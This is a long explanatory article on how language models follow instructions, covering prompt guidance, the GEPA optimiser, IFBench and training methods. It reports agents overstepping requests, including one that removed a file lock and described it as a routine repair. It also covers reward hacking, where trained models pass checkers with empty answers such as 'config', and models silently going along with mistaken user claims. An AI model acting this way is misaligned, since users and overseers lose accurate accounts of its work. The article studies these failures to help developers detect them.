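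Breunig's account and AlShikh's figures need not conflict. Breunig describes a model that reads too much into the user's words, while many of AlShikh's cases seem to involve a model that softens a request it interpreted correctly. Clear rules about scope might fix the first problem but do little for the second. AlShikh's prompts were already clear, and Breunig's evidence is one person's experience.

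*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives further examples of agents that go beyond a request. In one case, a user asked a Kimi model why it had chosen a certain way of handling errors. The model took the question as an instruction and edited three files. In another, an agent removed the lock that protected a file, made its edit and worked through sixty more messages without restoring the lock or mentioning what it had done. It had described each step as a routine repair of permissions, so even a user who read the log could have missed that the lock was gone.

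A company can also build changes into its product that users don't see. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it disclosed that safeguards would make the model less effective at some AI research, and that users would not see when this happened. Researchers objected, and the company later backed down. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic says that it limited a few AI research skills during training, and that users can see when the model hands certain topics over to Claude Opus 5. In November 2026 several users nonetheless accused Claude of sabotaging their machine-learning projects. According to Breunig, they offered screenshots but no experiment that others could repeat. A user who receives weak code can't tell whether the model lacked the skill, guessed wrongly or held back, which is why the earlier secrecy still damages trust in Anthropic.

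### How literally the labs say their models read

In 2025, Anthropic told customers that it had trained Claude 4 to follow instructions more precisely than earlier models, and that anyone who missed the old habit of going "above and beyond" might need to ask for it. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still lists literal instruction following among the features of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 that developers should know about. It warns that if a user writes "can you suggest some changes", Claude will sometimes only suggest them, even though the user may have wanted Claude to make them.

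Guidance for newer models warns of the opposite problem. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* praises the model's instruction following but says that it occasionally takes actions nobody requested, such as drafting an email. It suggests telling the model to report its assessment and stop when a user describes a problem or thinks out loud. The Kimi model would have needed a similar instruction.

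Anthropic offers two opposing prompts and lets developers choose between them, which suggests that no single default suits everyone. One tells Claude to infer and take the most useful action when the user's intent is unclear. The other tells Claude to provide information and recommendations until the user explicitly asks for a change.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* describes the model as reading prompts in a "literal and thorough manner". OpenAI also advises describing outcomes instead of steps, which is compatible with this description if the model follows goals and limits literally but chooses its own methods.

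But OpenAI's sample prompts don't always keep to that division. For editing and summarising, OpenAI suggests telling the model to preserve the requested length and structure, add no new claims, and "quietly improve clarity, flow, and correctness". Most people want an editor to improve clarity quietly, but a model that quietly improves correctness could change the manager's two hours to three, and a developer who copies this wording has permitted that change.

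Neither company gives figures for how often its models read a request literally, so these statements are best taken as advice from people who have watched many prompts fail. Both companies also recommend explaining the purpose of a task, which leaves the model less to guess. Anthropic compares "never use ellipses" with a version explaining that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud. Given that reason, a model can also avoid other symbols the program can't pronounce.

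### Literal reading or good guesses

A literal model is predictable. When the result is wrong, the manager can find the faulty sentence in the prompt, change it and foresee how the output will change. A validator also works best with literal compliance, because it can compare the output with what the prompt states. A model that sometimes improves on its instructions lacks both advantages, because the improvement may appear in one summary and be missing from the next.

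But no prompt contains everything its author wants, so a model that inferred nothing would be useless. The manager would have to specify that the summary should be in coherent English and use the report's facts. The dispute is over how much a model should infer.

DWIM's critics had noticed that the program's guesses suited Teitelman because he had made them. Breunig sees the same problem in current models. Engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic help decide what counts as the normal way to do a task, so their short prompts work well, while people with less typical needs have to spell them out. A model is likely to guess well about a common web page but poorly about what a particular company's legal department would accept, and it will sound equally confident in both cases.

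This favours inference where a wrong guess would do little harm and the context supplies the answer, and literal compliance where the user has made a deliberate choice. The model can therefore infer the duration of the outage, which is in the report, but should follow the instruction on refunds as written, since the manager chose it deliberately and even gave a reason. This division doesn't settle every case, and a model will sometimes misjudge which group an instruction is in, so the user's remaining protection is to find out what the model did.

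### "Do it, or say what you changed"

AlShikh's standard implies that the model should either do what the user asked or say what it changed. This works well for the refunds, which the model leaves out. If it thinks the director should know about them, it can say so to the manager, who may have a good answer.

The rule is too weak in the duration example. A model that writes "two hours" has done what the manager asked, so the rule doesn't require it to explain anything, and the finance director receives a wrong figure. The rule would also allow much of the failure in *XYEval* and the Pander Score, because those models went along with what the user had said. If a model has good reason to think an instruction is mistaken but follows it anyway, the rule should require it to say so.

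The model could then write "two hours" and point out the conflict, or write "three hours" and point out the change. The first is better if the manager has newer information than the report, and the second if the manager made a mistake. Either is acceptable as long as the manager reads the note before the director reads the summary. DWIM failed on this point at Xerox when, according to the Jargon File, it announced its assumption and then started deleting. An agent that emails the summary itself should ask before sending, even if it would include an honest note.

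The note also needs somewhere to go. Inside the summary, it would use up the 50 words and reach the wrong reader. The developer can add a field to the signature:

```python
notes: str = dspy.OutputField(
    desc="For the manager only: any fact, figure or explicit "
         "instruction you changed, or followed but believe is "
         "mistaken. Otherwise write 'none'.")
```

A few lines of code can hold every summary whose note isn't "none" until the manager approves it. The description limits notes to facts, figures and explicit instructions because the manager would soon start ignoring them if the model reported every corrected comma. For "two hours", a useful note would be "You asked for two hours, but the report gives 09:10 to 12:10. I kept your figure." A note such as "adjusted details for accuracy", like the agent's description of unlocking a file as a repair, would satisfy the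 rule without telling the manager what had changed.

A model may also leave the field empty when it shouldn't. The Gemini models in *XYEval* often didn't mention problems they had recognised, though instructions to speak up helped. With insistent customers, telling the models to defend their reasoning cut the share of conversations with unspoken disagreement from 14.5–26.2% to 7.5–10.1%. The new field is also an instruction to speak up, but nobody has tested it on business requests like AlShikh's, and it can't reveal a change the model doesn't recognise as one.

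So the manager shouldn't rely on the notes alone. Code can check the fixed parts of the request, for instance by searching the summary for "refund" when the manager has asked to leave refunds out. For the rest, a second model call can compare the finished summary with the instructions and list every difference. Kariyappa and Suh found that Gemma could nearly always detect when a finished answer had broken an earlier instruction about which language to use. A softened payment term is harder to spot than a reply in French, so somebody should still compare a contract draft with the agreement line by line.

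## Tuning prompts and models against a checkable metric

A developer can use the checks on the manager's summaries to improve the prompt or the model, as well as to catch bad summaries. Once a program can score answers, software can search for a prompt that produces higher-scoring ones, or the developer can train the model to produce them. The developer then expresses part of the intent as a set of inputs and a metric. Both methods optimize only for the metric, so they may lose qualities it doesn't measure.

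### A metric for the incident summaries

Suppose a developer collects old incident reports, and someone who knows each outage records the correct rating and whether the company owed refunds. A metric for the task could be:

```python
def score(report, answer):
    text = answer.summary.lower()
    problems = []
    if len(text.split()) > 50:
        problems.append("The summary has more than 50 words.")
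    if any(name.lower() in text for name in CUSTOMERS):
        problems.append("The summary names a customer.")
    if report.refunds_owed and "refund" not in text:
        problems.append("The summary leaves out the refunds.")
    if answer.severity != report.correct_severity:
        problems.append(f"The rating should be {report.correct_severity}.")
    return 1 - len(problems) / 4, problems
```

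The function returns a score between 0 and 1 and a written list of problems. A summary that gives the wrong cause of the outage gets full marks, and so does one that mentions "our largest client in Leeds". "No refunds are due" passes even when the company owes £40,000, because the text contains the word "refund". The two-word summary "Refunds owed" scores 1 if the rating is correct.

The score also weights all four problems equally. A summary that names a customer gets 0.75, and so does one with 51 words. The developer could give 0 for any failure, as the all-pass rate does, which is closer to what the manager needs. But a revised prompt that fixed three of four faults would score no higher than the original, so a search would have less information about which revisions help.

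### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a prompt optimiser that uses the comments as well as the score. Khattab is one of the authors. For the incident summaries, it would work like this:

1. Run the current prompt on three training reports and record the outputs, any reasoning, the scores and the comments.
2. Show these records and the prompt to a language model, which works out what in the prompt led to the successes and failures and writes a new version.
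3. Run the new version on the same three reports, and discard it if the score hasn't improved.
4. Otherwise, run it on a separate set of validation reports and add it to a pool of candidates.
5. Pick a candidate from the pool and repeat until the budget runs out, then return the candidate with the best average on the validation reports.

GEPA picks only among candidates that have the top score on at least one validation report, and favours those that lead on more of them. Suppose the pool contains three prompts:

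| Prompt | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

GEPA would revise B two-thirds of the time and A one-third of the time. It would never revise C, although A and C have the same average. A must contain something that works for the first report, and a later revision might combine that with B's strengths. When Agrawal and colleagues instead always revised the prompt with the best average, the search tended to get stuck, and the average gain on four tasks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1.

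The wording of the comments matters because GEPA tells the revising model to put all "niche and domain specific factual information" into the new prompt. If the manager had forgotten the four severity ratings, this is how they would get there. The metric above reports "names a customer" without repeating the name because a comment about Northgate Ltd could easily become an instruction not to mention Northgate Ltd, which would put the forbidden name in every prompt. The failed summaries contain the name too, so it could still get in, and someone should read the final prompt before using it.

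The table compares GEPA with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. Scores are out of 100, and the averages cover all six tasks in the study.

| Task | Qwen3 8B, original | Reinforcement learning | GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini, original | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several articles | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 69.0 |
| Protecting private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
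| Competition maths | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| Output constraints (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 52.7 |
| Average of six tasks | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 65.2 |

GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per task with Qwen3 8B, compared with 24,000 for reinforcement learning. Most of GEPA's runs checked candidates on the validation set. All six tasks together cost $86 with GPT-4.1 Mini.

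The gains were largest where the starting prompt left out the most. For the questions that need several articles, the starting prompt for one step was little more than an instruction to produce the field `query` from the fields `question` and `summary_1`. GEPA's prompt added that an earlier search had already found some documents and that the new query should look for what was missing. On IFBench, every request already states its constraints, so a better prompt has less to add. Qwen3 8B gained 1.7 points there, or about five of the 294 test requests. This fits earlier experiments, in which clearer instructions did little for a model that understood a constraint but failed to follow it.

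An optimiser will also find bad prompts if the score rewards them. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the metric and had GEPA search for harmless-looking additions that made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition maths. The result included remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and cut the share of correct answers from 76% to 10%.

### Why DSPy keeps the signature fixed

Agrawal and colleagues describe each model call in a program as having a prompt, model weights, an input schema and an output schema. An optimiser may change the prompt or the weights, but the schemas stay as the developer wrote them. DSPy's optimisers likewise do not change a signature's fields and types.

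Keeping the fields fixed protects everything that depends on them. The metric reads `answer.summary`, and the company's database stores `severity`. If an optimiser could add a fifth rating, it might raise the score and break the risk register. Fixed fields also let a developer replace the optimiser without rewriting the task. A team that had used MIPROv2, an older DSPy optimiser that searches for a combination of instructions and worked examples, could switch to GEPA and keep its signatures, metric and data. On GPT-4.1 Mini, MIPROv2 raised the six-task average by 5.6 points, and GEPA raised it by 12.2.

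The optimised prompt is less durable because it is tuned to one model, and a new model may need a new search. Some of the benefit can carry over, though. Prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points without further changes.

### From IFEval to IFBench

IFEval, from 2023, made instruction following something a program could score. It has about 540 prompts with 25 types of constraint, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas, and a short program to check each type. By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80%.

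Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had learned those 25 types rather than the general skill. They built IFBench, which adds 58 new types of constraint to 300 requests from real users. One requires the response to contain two statements for every question, and others involve counting, copying part of the prompt or controlling individual words. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%.

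That drop doesn't prove overfitting by itself, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult constraints. Their training experiments are better evidence. Adding more of IFEval's own constraint types to the training data raised scores on IFEval but made less difference on IFBench. Models also had more trouble with a familiar constraint when its numbers were unfamiliar. A model trained on limits such as "at most N sentences" with N between 20 and 40 did worse on tests with N between 1 and 20 than models trained on that range or a wider one.

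### Rewarding a model for passing checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the checking programs for training. The model answers the same prompt several times, a program scores each answer, and training makes the tokens of the better answers more likely. A common method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others for the same prompt:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

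If four summaries score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the first two have an advantage of about +0.87 and the other two about −0.87. If all four score the same, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

The choice between partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring therefore matters here too, and *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) describes a problem with each. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a weak model may never produce a fully compliant answer, so it gets no useful signal. Partial credit gives the same score to a summary that names a customer and one that omits the refunds, although they need opposite corrections.

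Pyatkin and colleagues trained models with partial credit, typically on 60,000 to 100,000 prompts built from IFEval's constraint types and 29 new ones that don't appear in IFBench. This raised the score of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than training on simpler ones, even though the tests never combine more than three.

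Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning on IFBench, giving each method 150 training examples. Reinforcement learning left Qwen3 8B slightly worse on the new constraints, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues' much larger and more varied training set produced a gain of 19 points. With a few hundred examples, rewriting the prompt with GEPA seems to work better than reinforcement learning, but it hasn't matched large-scale training's gains on precise constraints.

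### Crediting each constraint to the right tokens

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a good summary contains one customer's name, training rewards the name along with everything else. Several 2026 methods try to identify which tokens satisfied or broke each constraint.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, do this without a second model. Their software feeds the model its own finished answer twice, once after the full prompt and once after the prompt with a single constraint removed. At each token, it measures how much the model's predictions differ. A large difference suggests that the constraint matters there. The token's share of that constraint's advantage is then multiplied by

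w = (1 − β) + β × (difference at this token / average difference)

With β = 0.5, half of the credit is spread evenly across the tokens and half is divided in proportion to the differences. When the constraint was to end with a given phrase, the phrase made up 4.4% of Qwen2.5-7B's tokens but accounted for 39.6% of the difference. Each token in the phrase would therefore get about five times the average credit.

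Compared with the same training but evenly spread credit, this raised the all-pass rate on IFBench from 36.4% to 38.8% for Qwen3 4B and from 35.7% to 38.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. Repeated training runs varied by about 1.5 to 2.6 points, so the gains are modest. Qwen2.5-7B also got worse on another constraint benchmark, and training took 10 to 20% longer. The method can't help with the manager's 50-word limit. No particular word makes a summary too long, so Zhai and colleagues leave the credit for length evenly spread.

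*Rubrics to Tokens* instead trains a separate model to mark the relevant tokens, using labels from a stronger model. The paper reports better results than all its baselines. The method did less well in a later paper by some of the same researchers, *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026). On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it averaged 37.7% across seven benchmarks, compared with 41.7% for ordinary training with partial credit. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the two scored almost the same.

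Zheng and colleagues train a small student model with the help of a teacher already trained to follow constraints. Their method removes constraints from the teacher's prompt one at a time, and the change in the teacher's probabilities shows which of the student's tokens each constraint supports. The student reached 51.4%, compared with 48.9% for the best other method that also learned from the teacher. It beat the teacher on one benchmark, but not on IFBench.

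All these methods make it more efficient to train for whatever the checker rewards. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that this also makes it easier to optimise a badly specified reward.

### Answers that satisfy only the checker

IFBench's programs check only whether the text meets the constraints, not whether it answers the request. Pyatkin and colleagues saw the consequence in 2025 when they gave a trained model a problem about the best price for flowers and required it to include certain words. The model filled its answer with repetitions of "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview" without solving the problem.

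Yoon, Seo and colleagues studied this systematically in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (October 2026). One user wanted definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list marked with "!?!?" instead of bullets. A trained model returned the four words with the markers but no definitions, and the checker passed the answer. Another user wanted some code explained without using any word more than five times. The whole answer was "config", which the checker also passed.

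Large models can also meet a checkable requirement while answering the request badly. Three model judges rated DeepSeek V4 Pro's explanation 9.33 out of 10 when the prompt contained only the request. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and its rating fell to 2.00.

The researchers don't report what share of passing answers were empty like these, but they do report average quality for five set-ups of small models, before and after training. The last column covers only requests where the original model failed the check and the trained one passed.

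| Model | Requests with all constraints met | Quality out of 10 | Change in quality on new passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0% | 4.51 | |
| Trained on the checker's score | 44.9% | 2.96 | −2.05 |
| Trained with CALIF, the proposed correction | 34.6% | 4.59 | −0.28 |

Training also lowered quality by 1.26 points on requests the original model already passed, so the damage wasn't limited to hard cases. All three pairs of publicly released OLMo 3 models in the comparison showed the same pattern, although their training covered other tasks too.

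Some loss of quality is unavoidable. The judges rated how well each text answered the request without its constraints, and an explanation that must not repeat any word will usually be worse than an ordinary one. But CALIF's results suggest that much of the loss was avoidable. They don't show exactly how much, because CALIF passed fewer new requests, and those may have been the easier ones.

Besides the checker's score, CALIF measures how probable the trained model's answer would be as the original model's reply to the request without the constraints. For example, "Config" is an improbable reply to someone who wants an explanation of some code. Before training, the original model writes two reference answers, one to the full prompt and one to the request alone. The probability of the first sets a floor, and the probability of the second, which is normally higher, sets a ceiling.

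| Probability of the new answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below the floor | The checker's score |
| Between floor and ceiling | The checker's score, plus 0.1 if the answer meets any constraint |
| Above the ceiling | 0 |

The ceiling is there because models can also raise probability without improving their answers. When Yoon and colleagues simply gave a bonus for more probable answers, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to repeat itself, since repeated phrases are easy to predict. Its average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

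Pyatkin and colleagues had tried another correction, a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer. An answer that passed at least part of the check gained a point if the reward model also scored it highly, and lost half a point otherwise. AlpacaEval 2, which measures general answer quality, shows the trade-off for Tülu 3:

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
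| None | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checker only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checker and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Both corrections removed more than half of the improvement on IFBench. Some of that improvement must have come from worthless answers like "config".

### Reading a leaderboard

Scores on IFBench have risen a lot since 2025. Grok 4.3 leads the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), which developed IFBench, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 77.1%, GPT-5.5 at 75.9%, and Claude Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models between 54.3% and 58.6%.

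These scores measure how well a model meets constraints, not the quality of its answers. Among the frontier models that Yoon and colleagues tested, those that met more constraints tended to answer the request less well. A high score could therefore mislead a buyer who wants useful summaries. A low score isn't evidence of good answers either, since a model can fail both the constraint and the request.

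Rankings also depend on which constraints a benchmark contains. Gemini 3.1 Pro is far ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 on IFBench, but in Vasileva's tests Claude's all-pass rate stayed above half up to a larger number of constraints. The scoring rule can matter too. IFBench has a strict score and a loose one, which also accepts an answer if it passes after the program removes its first or last line. The loose score is reasonable when the removed line is just "Here is your summary", but the manager needs the strict score if the last line might name Northgate Ltd.

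A benchmark also becomes less informative as developers train for it. In the May article, an Artificial Analysis staff member said IFBench hadn't saturated. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its overall index "due to saturation", explaining that it no longer separated the leading models well enough. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private test sets more weight in the index to prevent gaming. Secret questions are harder to train on, but a secret checker that accepts "config" would still reward empty answers.

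The most useful leaderboard for the manager's company is a small one it builds itself. The company could run each model on old incident reports, apply the metric to the summaries, and have someone read twenty of those that passed.

### Changing the prompt, the weights or the checker

Each of the three changes repairs a different problem:

| Change | What it takes | What it can repair | Main risk |
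|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | A metric, perhaps a few hundred examples and a modest budget | Missing facts and unclear instructions | Rules that suit only the examples or the current model |
| The weights | Access to the model, many varied prompts and specialised hardware | Constraints the model understands but often breaks | Worse answers outside what the checker measures |
| The checker | Someone who knows what a good answer is | A score that rewards the wrong answers | New loopholes |

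A developer can read an optimised prompt and delete a bad rule, but has to test a trained model to find its side effects, because its weights aren't a readable list of rules. Changing the checker affects the summaries only indirectly, by determining what optimising the prompt or training the weights will achieve.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, show how much the choice of checker matters. They measured how often different checkers picked, from a pair of answers, the one that followed the instructions better. Code was right 60.6% of the time when the answers differed in length, format or keywords, but only 13.2% of the time when they differed in style or content. A reasoning model acting as judge was right 31.5% of the time on the first group and 48.1% on the second. Using code for the first group and the judge for the second gave 61.3% and 48.1%, which is better than either alone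 but still leaves many errors.

Training an early version of Tülu 3 on this combined check raised its strict IFEval score from 68.4% to 84.5% and its AlpacaEval 2 score from 7.9 to 22.0. In Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell. The two experiments began with versions of Tülu at different stages of training, so the better checker may not be the only reason for the difference.

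The manager's developer should therefore start with the metric and look for bad summaries that pass it before running any optimiser. "Refunds owed" should fail, as should "No refunds are due" and a fluent summary with the wrong cause. A model judge that compares each summary with a short list of facts recorded for the report would catch most of these. After that, a prompt search takes little enough effort to be worth trying, provided the developer holds back some reports for a final test. Fifty reports are few for this, because if fifteen are held back, a single summary changes the pass rate by almost seven percentage points. Training the weights makes sense only if the company runs its own model, produces a great many summaries, and still sees failures that neither the prompt nor a retry can fix.
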